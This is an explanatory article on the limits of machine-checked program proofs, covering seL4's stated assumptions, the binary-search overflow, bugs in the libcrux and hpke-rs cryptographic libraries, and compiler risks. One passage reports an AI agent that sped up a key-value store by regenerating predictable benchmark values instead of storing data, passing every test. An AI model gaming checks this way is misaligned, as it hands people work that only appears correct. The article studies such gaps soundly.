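# What a machine-checked correctness proof leaves unverified in deployed software

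## What does a machine-checked proof about a program establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires. Testing compares the program's results with the expected ones for some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the description allows, usually far more than anyone could try. These proofs are long and mostly tedious, and people who check them by eye miss mistakes, so since the 1970s researchers have built software to check them. A machine-checked proof is one that such software has accepted.

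Programs with machine-checked correctness proofs used to be tiny. The operating-system kernel seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small kernel that shares out a machine's memory and processor among programs and keeps those programs apart. Its code came to about 7,500 lines of C. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that the first correctness proofs for seL4 took around 20 person-years, and that by 2014 the kernel's specifications and proofs ran to 480,000 lines.

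Software that has been proved correct can still fail in use. The proof shows that the program's text is correct if certain assumptions about what it runs on hold. A deployed system also includes a compiler, libraries, a processor, settings and callers, any of which may be unverified.

### The theorem is an if-then statement

A correctness proof needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output is in ascending order and contains the same elements as the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Writing a specification takes care even for textbook problems. Ringer and colleagues work through a program that decides whether a string matches a pattern, such as whether "aaab" matches "any number of a's, then a b". Their specification is a set of rules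 for when a string matches. To gain confidence in the rules, they try cases with obvious answers and link the rules to a formal theory of such patterns that other researchers had built.

The proof also needs an *environment model*, a formal description of whatever it relies on outside the program, such as the programming language, the operating system and the hardware. For example, what `a + b` does depends on the language and the machine, so whoever writes the proof has to define its behaviour before proving anything.

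A *proof checker* is a program that takes a theorem and a candidate proof and checks that every step follows by a rule of logic. In proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle/HOL, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof, so a person can find it by any means, including large and possibly buggy automation. This kernel is unrelated to an operating-system kernel.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running system, but that the proof does not show to be correct. It includes the checker's kernel and, usually, the compiler and the processor.

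Write P for the program, M for the environment model and S for the specification. The theorem then has this form:

> For every run e in Runs(P, M): e satisfies S.

Here Runs(P, M) is the set of all the ways P can run in a world that behaves as M describes. The theorem holds for every run in that set, a guarantee no amount of testing can match, but it does not cover runs outside the set. If a memory chip flips a bit and M does not include bit flips, the actual run is not in Runs(P, M), so the theorem remains true but does not apply to that run. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, that no observation of a real machine can refute a sound proof, because the proof is not about the real machine.

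*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, points out that a program may still work when an assumption fails, because people add some assumptions only to make the proof easier. If M contradicts itself, however, it admits no runs, and every specification holds trivially. A theorem of this kind is therefore only as informative as its "if" part is realistic, which the checker cannot determine.

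### Binary search over two kinds of integers

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value, over and over. The program keeps two indices, `low` and `high`, that bracket the remaining range, and on each round it computes

```java
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

rounded down. The proof is short. While the loop runs, low ≤ high, so 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, and halving gives low ≤ mid ≤ high. The program therefore looks only at positions inside the range. Each round discards at least the middle position, so the loop ends. Because the list is sorted, the discarded part never contains the value unless the program has just found it. Over the integers of ordinary mathematics, which have no largest member, this is all correct.

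Java's `int` type has 32 bits, and its largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps around, which in effect subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a search of a very large array has reached low = 1,400,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000. The sum should be 3,000,000,000, but Java computes −1,294,967,296. It halves this to −647,483,648 and tries to read the array at that position, so the program stops with an error. In C the consequences are unpredictable.

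Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts this bug's history. Jon Bentley had tested the program and published a proof of the algorithm in his book *Programming Pearls*, but the fault went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's version in Java's standard library had the same fault for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. It takes an array of roughly a billion elements to trigger the fault. Nobody had arrays that large in the 1980s, but they were routine at Google by 2006.

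Bentley's proof was an informal argument for human readers, but a machine check would also have missed the mistake if the proof had used the same integers. The standard integer types in Coq, Isabelle/HOL and Lean (another proof assistant) are unbounded. The checker would have accepted Bentley's argument written with those types, and rightly, because every step is valid. Exposing the fault requires a model of Java's actual arithmetic. In that model, the step from low ≤ high to low ≤ mid has no proof, so a person attempting one gets stuck on exactly the line with the bug.

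One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never computes the large sum and gives 1,500,000,000 in the example. Bloch first proposed a different fix for C, which still added two signed numbers. He corrected it in 2008 after Antoine Trux, a reader at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows.

### Two places where a true theorem can mislead

Computer Things classifies the binary search fault as a case of proving the wrong property, but concedes that it could equally be called a broken assumption. The second reading, which blames the model rather than the specification, seems better. The proof's arithmetic never matched the machine's, while nobody's idea of what binary search should do changed between 1986 and 2006.

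*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on this distinction. It starts from stakeholder intent, I, which is what the responsible people want, and the real world, W, in which the program will run. Neither exists as a document. Developers instead have a written specification, S (the paper calls it R, for requirements), and a written model of the environment, M. The *requirement gap* is the difference between S and I, and the *model gap* is the difference between M and W. People want to know that P does what they intend in the real world, but they can prove only that P meets S under M.

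A requirement gap can be very simple. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that factors a number C, with the specification that it produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, but −1 and −14 meet the new specification. Computer Things gives a more recent example, leftpad, a routine that pads text to a given width. Several people have submitted machine-checked proofs of leftpad, and the proved versions count characters the way their programming language does. The Lean version adds too little padding to a Hebrew letter with several marks attached, because it counts the marks as separate characters while a reader sees one letter.

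As an example of a problem with the model, Krentsel and colleagues mention crash-consistency proofs, which show that a storage system's data survives a sudden loss of power. Such a proof may assume that a command to flush data to the disk has certain effects. If the device behaves differently, the system can lose data even though the proof is valid.

One failure can involve both gaps. In an example Krentsel and colleagues often use, an AI agent was assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Throughput rose about sixfold and every correctness test passed, but the new version did not store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked. The specification had never required the store to keep arbitrary data (a requirement gap), and the test workload did not resemble real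 data (a model gap). The agent's work was checked with a test suite, but a proof against the same specification and workload would also have succeeded.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both of these from what they call the *evaluation gap*, where an evaluator accepts a program that violates its own specification on some run that M admits. Tests leave this gap open because they cover only some runs, but a sound proof closes it completely. Software developers have probably spent most of their debugging time on errors of this kind.

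Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the other two gaps as closed. Showing that M leaves out nothing important requires comparing M with the world, which no reasoning inside M can do. A bigger model M′ would need the same comparison. The specification is hard to certify because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded problems. For example, an 8-bit adder that must output (x + y) mod 256 has 65,536 possible input pairs. If that output is all anyone wants, and the rules of Boolean logic are fixed, both gaps close. They reopen if anyone also cares about the adder's speed or temperature.

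### What seL4's developers say they assume

If nobody can prove the assumptions complete, the next best thing is to publish them. The seL4 project does this unusually well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the following, in language that needs no background in formal methods:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines of ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Hardware:** the machine works to its specification, untampered and within its operating conditions.
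- **Hardware management:** the kernel handles the caches and the address-translation buffer correctly.
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- **Virtual memory:** the developers found every condition that memory needs in order to behave normally while the kernel runs.
- **Direct memory access:** devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
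- **Side channels (confidentiality proof only):** the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak.
- **Logic:** the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent.
- **Prover:** the proof assistant checked this particular proof correctly.

The developers are unusually candid about two of these items. On virtual memory, they write that the proof does not force them to be complete and that readers have to trust them to have found all the conditions. On side channels, they say the assumption is false, since the proof does not cover timing. The list omits the compiler and linker, the tools that turn source code into a binary, because on some processor types a separate automatic tool verifies their output.

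It also helps to state the size of the unverified code, because an auditor who reads "about 340 lines" can estimate how long the audit will take. "We assume the low-level code is correct" would be equally true but much less useful.

The last item failed for Lean in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a file, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic. According to the developers' account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel skipped a check on certain unused parameters in type definitions. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example and released it as Lean 4.32.2 (2026; notes in the Lean Language Reference). An unrelated bug let the file past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. More fixes followed in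 August, and the notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), also in the Lean Language Reference, describe another false proof that both checkers accepted. The Collatz file and its successors were built deliberately, and an honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. For honest proofs, the seL4 developers' advice to worry about the other assumptions first still seems right. For a proof from a source that might cheat, it makes sense to run more than one up-to-date checker.

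### Does this make "verification" the wrong word?

Long before the two-gap framework, writers observed that proofs concern models, and they drew harsher conclusions from this. Smith opens with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because designers who had not thought of the moon would also have left it out of the specification and the model.

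Smith pictured three boxes in a row: the program, the model, and the world. Mathematical logic has a detailed theory of how the program relates to the model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world, and he thought systems commonly fail there. A simulation doesn't help, since its author builds it from the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other. He still saw value in attempting a proof, because it makes people spell out their model, and they often find bugs along the way.

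The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and so can be reasoned about deductively, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. He argued that knowledge of what physical things do comes from experience and is never certain, so no completely reliable method of guaranteeing what a program will do is possible, even in theory.

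Ten researchers responded with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), accusing Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said people in the field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware and had written carefully about the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised something very similar. In the disputed 1969 passage, Hoare wrote that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

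The logician Jon Barwise, who tried to calm the debate, quoted the same passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader then wrote in to say that Barwise had dropped the phrase "in any given environment" from Hoare's sentence about executing the program. Hoare had therefore included the "if" part of the theorem, but the quotation left it out. Barwise replied that the restored phrase does not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and Fetzer's objection applies only to the physical surroundings.

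His own answer to Fetzer is that program verification is applied mathematics and has the same limits. Every calculation about a physical object depends on a model fitting the object, which nobody can prove, yet people still use such calculations to predict orbits. He thought the available models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work. He trusted models of a computer's users and surroundings less, and expected the worst surprises there.

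This seems right, and on the philosophical point there is not much left to argue about. One of the ten signatories of the 1989 letter, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a magazine column that formal verification can show only the consistency of two formal models, which is Smith's position nearly word for word. (A blog post by egdaylight quotes the column alongside Smith's paper.)

Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, argued in 2009 that it takes 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so anyone attacking or defending the system can concentrate on what remains. Murray and van Oorschot, who quote him, compare proof with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Relying on fuzzing also means assuming that the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach during fuzzing, which is almost certainly false for any sizeable program.

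Some direct evidence supports Klein's view. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that AI had written and proved in Lean. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results as 105 million executions without a single memory fault in the proved application code. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

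But the reply works only for assumptions that someone has written down and that readers can understand. Murray and van Oorschot call lists of such assumptions fine print, and give evidence that people skip it. In February 2018 Google returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's own page explaining why the proofs don't guarantee this was near the top of the results for "seL4 proofs". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

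Other assumptions go unlisted because they are omissions from the model. In November 2012 the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel prevents separated programs from passing information to each other through stored data. They warned that the proof might miss a leak if someone moved seL4 to a new processor with registers that the kernel never reads. Within a month Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor the proof already covered. ARM chips keep a small record of whether a program has reserved a memory location, and the kernel did not clear it when switching programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to the next. The hardware model omitted this record because the kernel never used it. Within months the team began a systematic search for other such state, using a much more detailed model of the ARM instruction set whose developers had tested it extensively against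 real processors.

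## How much of the shipped code does the proof cover?

seL4's developers publish roughly how many lines their proof leaves out, but few other projects do. A product that its makers call "formally verified" may have proofs for all of its code or only for a handful of core routines, and a user often has to read the build files to find out which. The *verification boundary* is the line between code that has machine-checked proofs and code that people rely on without them.

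The line between proved and unproved code can fall in a surprising place even when everyone is honest. Proofs take a long time to write, so a project usually starts by proving code whose mistakes are hard to spot by eye, such as the arithmetic inside an encryption routine. It then releases this core with unproved modules and hand-written wrappers, which are thin layers of code that give the core a convenient interface.

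Fast libraries also tend to contain several versions of the same routine. One is portable and runs anywhere, while the others use a particular processor family's SIMD instructions, which work on several numbers at once. A proof of one version doesn't cover the others. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how an AI system, CryptoProver, proved that the ChaCha20 encryption code in RustCrypto, a set of Rust libraries, meets the published standard. The proof covers the portable version but not the SIMD versions, and an ordinary PC runs a SIMD version.

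Fallback code is easy to overlook because it runs only on machines that lack some instruction. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a partly verified Rust library, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two Arm machines. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* traces the difference to an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a standard hash function. Processors without it ran an unverified substitute, which passed on the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the corrupted hashes led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

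A proof also applies only to the version of the code that someone checked. If a developer later edits the code and nobody reruns the checker, the "verified" label applies to the old version rather than the one that ships.

### How one unproved line becomes a premise

A *verification bypass* is a marker that makes a verifier accept a statement or function body without proof. Most tools have several. Lean and Isabelle have `sorry`, Coq has `Admitted`, and F*, the proof language behind libcrux, has `admit` and `assume`. Verus, a verifier for Rust, has `external_body`, which makes it accept a function's stated contract without checking the body. Bypasses let a person postpone a hard step and see whether the rest of the proof works. Some are unavoidable. For example, a processor instruction has no source code to verify, so somebody has to state its behavior as an axiom.

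The messaging app Signal has a real example in its public source code. In October 2025 Signal announced SPQR, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet, a protocol that keeps renewing a conversation's keys by a method meant to withstand quantum computers. It uses libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret. The sender computes a secret and a ciphertext from the recipient's public key, and the recipient recovers the same secret from the ciphertext. In SPQR the sender does this in two steps and saves some data in between. Cut down to the lines that matter here, the code in Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* works like this:

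```rust
#[ensures(state.len() == 2080)]
fn encaps1(header) {
    let state = vec![0; encaps_state_len()];
    // ... libcrux fills in the state ...
    assume!(state.len() == 2080);   // accepted without proof
    // ... return the state ...
}

#[requires(state.len() == 2080)]
fn encaps2(key, state) { /* ... */ }
```

The `ensures` line is what the verifier must prove about the function's result, and the `requires` line is what it must prove before every call. The length of the state comes from a libcrux function, `encaps_state_len()`, and the `assume!` line makes the verifier accept without proof that this length is 2,080. The `ensures` line of `encaps1` then follows immediately, and any proved code that passes the state on to `encaps2` can use that guarantee to satisfy the `requires` line. Both checks therefore depend on an unproved assumption that does not appear in either function's contract.

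The claim is very probably true. But if a later version of libcrux used a longer state, `encaps2` would crash, because it converts the state to a fixed size and halts the program if the size is wrong. The proofs would still pass, even though one of their main purposes was to rule out crashes.

An assumption that contradicts other known facts is worse, because the verifier can then prove anything, as with a self-contradictory environment model.

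### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptographic software, develops libcrux. It also develops hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to someone's public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works at the auditing firm Symbolic Software, which published many of the details in blog posts. (Current copies of the paper and the posts call Cryspen "CE Labs".)

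One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal. ML-KEM works with polynomials of 256 coefficients. Each coefficient is a whole number below 3,329 and takes two bytes to store. A program can store the two bytes in either order, so the number 3 becomes either 03 00 or 00 03. Programmers call this order endianness. libcrux has separate implementations for different processors, and they did not all use the same order in the two-step interface that Cryspen had added for Signal.

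Such a disagreement is most likely to do harm in the saved state. Its 2,080 bytes are exactly enough for four polynomials (4 × 512 bytes) and a 32-byte value. If one implementation saves the state and another loads it in the opposite byte order, a coefficient of 3 becomes 768 and nearly all the others change too. `encaps2` then computes the last 128 bytes of the ciphertext from the wrong values. The recipient recovers a different secret from the sender's and cannot decrypt what follows. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the full paper, mentions failures for users on several operating systems until the problem was fixed.

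The proofs about Signal's two functions could not have caught this because they concern lengths, and putting the 2,080 bytes in the wrong order doesn't change the length. The test in the same file runs all the steps in one go on one machine, so it passes as long as an implementation is internally consistent.

The second example is a mistake in a specification. To keep ciphertexts short, ML-KEM compresses each coefficient to a d-bit number y and later scales it back up. With q = 3,329, the standard defines decompression as

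> Decompress(y) = q·y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Integer division rounds down, so a program must add half the divisor before dividing to get the nearest whole number. Decompression divides by 2^d, so it should add 2^(d−1). Compression divides by q, which is 3,329, so it should add 1,664. The libcrux specification added 1,664 in both places. For d = 4 and y = 1, the correct result is (3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208. The specification gave (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which rounds down to 312, and it decompressed 0 to 104 instead of 0.

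Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* slightly overstates the disagreement when it reports that the two formulas differ on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. For d = 11, they agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0. But the specification was certainly wrong, and had been since August 2024.

The Rust code that users ran had the correct formula, but its specification had the wrong one, so any attempt to prove that they agreed should have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to write that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The build settings made F* accept the encryption module that linked the code to the specification without checking the module's proofs, yet a status file in the repository listed the module as fully verified. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort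 to Verify the Rust* (2025) notes that an incorrect specification can be either trivially easy or impossible to verify. A team is much better off when verification is impossible, because a failed proof can reveal the error, but this only helps if someone attempts the proof.

The same specification file had a second error, though the Rust code was again right. ML-KEM moves polynomials into a transformed representation to multiply them quickly, and the specification of encryption left out the step that converts one product back before adding it to other terms.

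The third error on the proof side was a false lemma (a small theorem that other proofs use) about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers. The lemma stated that each result fits in a single bit, but 12-bit numbers range from 0 to 4,095. A developer added it in March 2025, apparently by copying the lemma for one-bit numbers, in a change whose stated purpose was to remove a bypass. F* never checked the lemma because its module was on a "slow" list, and the default settings skipped the proofs of modules on that list. In the reduced mode that F* used instead, the proof script accepted every goal without trying to prove it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned the slow proofs on. The status file had "yes" in every column for this module too, though a comment at the top of the source file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked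 it.

The last of the four is in libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes an error in the formal model of AVX2, Intel's SIMD instructions, where the definition of multiplication computes x·x instead of x·y. An annotation hides this definition from the automatic prover, which works instead from axioms that describe correct multiplication. Symbolic Software concludes that the prover would accept incorrect code as correct. That seems too strong. The axioms match the hardware's behavior, so ordinary proofs from them should reach correct conclusions. But the axioms contradict the hidden definition, so a proof that used both could establish any claim, including a false one.

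### Where the other bugs were

Most of the bugs in unverified code were in the parts that called or connected proved routines. Cryspen listed 27 modules of libcrux's ML-DSA code for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding. The top-level code for creating keys, signing and checking signatures was on a separate list of code that F* accepts without checking. A program checking a signature must reject it if any of certain numbers is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, and the encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072. Because of a misplaced factor of two, libcrux compared the numbers with 262,066, so the check could never reject anything. A malicious signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused.

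The hpke-rs library numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter, which overflowed to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, much as the sum overflows in Bloch's binary search. The library used this counter to derive each message's nonce, a value that must be different for every message. When nonces repeat under one key, an attacker can recover or forge messages. The code checked for overflow, but it compared the counter with a number too large for a 32-bit counter to reach.

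Another case involves an unproved wrapper in libcrux-psq, a related package. When someone had tampered with a ciphertext, the proved decryption routine correctly returned an error, but the wrapper responded to that error by crashing the program. The correct error handling was just below, commented out.

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's summary of them and adds a case that fits each.

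| Type of failure | A case that fits |
| --- | --- |
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model in the proof | The faulty substitute for the SHA-3 instruction |
| Code that calls proved routines omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs never rejected an all-zero shared secret, as its standard requires |
| The specification is consistent but lacks a rule that users need | Each ECDSA signature had a second valid form, which Bitcoin's rules exclude |
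| Code that joins proved pieces joins them wrongly | Ed25519 key generation fixed certain bits before hashing the seed instead of after, which cost 5 bits of randomness |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The decompression constant |

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He says the difference is in how the two projects manage them. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of the library, reruns the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. This doesn't establish that Amazon's library has fewer bugs, but its users can find out what has been verified.

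### Did the proved code itself have bugs?

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded a week after the first findings came out with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agrees that verified libraries have bugs and argues that they mostly turn up outside the verified parts. His best evidence is HACL*, an older library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified F* code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs connect the result to each platform. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, such as mishandled byte order on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

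The stubs are a little over 1% as large as the generated code, so the record is impressive. But Bhargavan doesn't say how many bugs were in the stubs, and code that handles differences between platforms may be unusually error-prone whether or not the rest is verified. He also writes that the team had to change the code as well as the proofs to fix the two specification errors, which suggests that the checker had accepted code that matched an incorrect specification.

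Bhargavan acknowledged two of the recent libcrux bugs. One was the SHA-3 substitute, which he had written himself and which never ran on the newer Arm machines where he tested it. He added that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied with the two ML-KEM specification errors and the false lemma, and found the multiplication error soon afterwards. Symbolic Software says Cryspen had already blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. But an advisory that Cryspen published on the day of Bhargavan's reply, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults.

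Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means code that users run and whose correctness proof somebody has checked. None of the thirteen findings involves such code giving a wrong result. The four proof-side findings were all mistakes in a specification or proof that did not affect the running code.

But a user reading the status file would have understood "verified" differently, and in that sense Symbolic Software is right. The file listed modules as verified when the default build skipped their proofs, and as a result a false lemma and a wrong specification went unnoticed. Bhargavan himself counts specification errors among the bugs of HACL*. He also writes that all the code in the repository must be reverified before anyone merges a proposed change. That is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip the slow proofs, and the build files are better evidence here than either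 side's description.

Cryspen's public claims also varied in precision. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, described the ML-KEM implementation that Signal uses as formally verified for functional correctness and mentioned no exceptions. The package's description, which Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) reproduces, was more precise. It listed only the portable and AVX2 code as verified, although the package also contains a version for Neon, the SIMD instructions of the Arm processors in most phones. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, reports that F* checked the proofs for 58.4% of the shipped ML-KEM code and for none of the Neon version.

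Cryspen has since fixed the ML-DSA faults. When Symbolic Software (2026) ran its own test suite in March, libcrux 0.0.8 passed 54 of the 78 ML-KEM tests and failed none. Another advisory, GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa*, describes an edge case in which the AVX2 code for checking signatures gives a wrong result when it should reject the signature. If Cryspen had a checked correctness proof for that function, this would be the first real counterexample to Bhargavan's sentence, but it is unclear from the advisory whether such a proof existed.

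### The proof may be about a translation

F* cannot read Rust, so a tool called hax translates the Rust source into F*, and the proofs are about the translation. If hax changes or drops part of a program's meaning, F* can correctly verify a program that differs from the one users run. The same risk exists wherever a tool turns source code into a model for a prover, so the translator belongs in the trusted computing base.

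Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, looked for such losses in hax. He describes translation steps that distort meaning, operations that the model includes without describing what they do, and bypasses that let unproved facts in. He also built five demonstrations, each with a security gap that functional tests could not reveal. All five compiled, passed those tests and went through hax without a warning. Because he built the gaps deliberately, the demonstrations show that such gaps are possible, but not how often they arise by accident.

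Proofs that go through a translator still find real bugs, particularly when they cover more than the arithmetic. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one in a Rust version of SHA-3. The routine that hands out the hash's output works in blocks of eight bytes. If a call began in the middle of a block, the routine wrote the leftover bytes, then overwrote them by writing the whole blocks from the start of the output. A program that asks for all its output in one call never triggers this, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA ask for theirs in several calls. The proof could not be completed for calls that start mid-block, and a proof of the core hash computation alone would have missed the bug.

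### What a reader can check

Much of what Kobeissi found was visible in the repository, and he recommends an audit that needs only a text editor and command-line tools. Someone deciding whether to rely on a verified product can ask the following questions. Only comparing a specification with its standard requires understanding the proofs.

- Which files have proofs? The build scripts are the place to look, since they determine what the checker examines. For Rust's standard library, which volunteers are verifying piece by piece, *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust* proposes linking every piece of unsafe code (code for which Rust's compiler cannot guarantee memory safety) to the finished work that verified it.
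- Which properties do the proofs establish? The description of mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library in C, is a good model. Its developers have proved that the C code has no memory or integer overflows, and that the assembly code is functionally correct. C code that computed the wrong ciphertext could still satisfy the first claim. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) is similarly specific: its proofs rule out certain classes of undefined behaviour in each verified function. Where a project does claim functional correctness, it pays to compare the specification with the published standard, constants first. Proofs of correctness also leave out leaks through timing, and the libcrux project warns that it has not verified its compiled programs against them.
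- Which build targets do they cover? A phone, a laptop and an old server may each run a different version of the same routine. The version to ask about is the one that the user's own machine selects, including any fallback.
- Which bypasses remain? A text search for `admit`, `assume`, `sorry`, `axiom`, `external_body` and `lax` finds many of them. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms it depends on, and an unfinished proof shows up there. Coq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`. A text search can miss some. The axioms behind libcrux's faulty multiplication were ordinary-looking declarations in an interface file, and they counted as axioms only because no file supplied their proofs.
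- When did the proofs last run, and with what settings? A green badge on a project's page may mean only that the checker ran in a mode that skips the slow modules. The log of the latest automatic run should show the version of the code that the user is about to install, with full checking switched on. If there is no such log, the user can run the proofs, or ask the developers for the output.

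## Can the compiler undo what was proved about the source code?

Even a complete machine-checked proof usually covers only source code. Processors run a binary, a file of numeric instructions that a chain of tools produces from the source. A mistake by one of those tools, called a miscompilation, can make the binary violate the specification even though the source meets it.

### The steps from source to binary

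Some proved programs are written in the language of a proof assistant, which is even further from machine code than C or Rust. *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) compares two ways of turning such programs into binaries. Rocq, formerly called Coq, uses *extraction*, which deletes the proofs, since they don't affect the program's results, and translates the rest into OCaml, an established language with its own compiler. Lean's compiler optimises the program itself, adds code to manage memory, and generates C. Extraction is simpler and so easier to review, and researchers have even verified a version of it. But on a small set of benchmarks, Lean programs ran about 2.5 times slower when Dima compiled them through Rocq's pipeline. With either method, an ordinary compiler usually turns the resulting OCaml or C into a binary.

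Extracted code can violate what was proved about it when it calls handwritten code. Coq lets a developer declare a function without defining it and supply OCaml code for it later. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) declare a function as returning a number of at least 3, then supply code that returns 0. They prove in Coq that a second function, which calls the first, always returns true, but it returns false in the compiled program.

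The compiler's front end then reads the source text and determines what each expression means. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a five-line example that compares a signed byte holding 1 with an unsigned byte holding 255. The version of the GCC compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 wrongly evaluated 1 as greater.

Next, the optimiser rewrites the program to make it faster. Each rewrite is valid only under certain conditions, and a compiler that checks them carelessly can change what the program does. The back end then chooses processor instructions and prints them as assembly, a text format with roughly one instruction per line. One experimental compiler that Monniaux and Boulmé examined printed "and" where it had chosen "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. No one noticed the mistake for a while because few programs need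 that instruction.

Finally, an assembler turns the assembly text into machine code, and a linker joins the result to libraries and fills in the addresses. The joined pieces have to follow the same conventions. For example, when a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, code from one compiler may rely on the upper half being zero, while code from another leaves arbitrary bits there. The combined program can then fail even if each compiler is correct by its own convention.

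### Programs that break the rules of C

Even a compiler with no bugs can undo a proof. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, such as following a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer. If a program does any of these, the standard permits any result, and compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. Yang and colleagues report that GCC, LLVM (the other main open-source compiler) and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1) > x` as always true, although they also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. A program that used that comparison to detect overflow would have lost the check.

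A routine cleanup of Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted programs safely, introduced an expression that shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. Such a shift is undefined, so the compiler replaced a safety check with an instruction that does nothing.

A proof about C source therefore has to show that the program never does anything undefined. For `x + 1` with a signed 32-bit `x`, it must show that `x` is below 2,147,483,647 whenever the program reaches that line. The tool that translates seL4's C code for the prover inserts such conditions, called guards, before operations that could be undefined. The seL4 team had to prove every guard.

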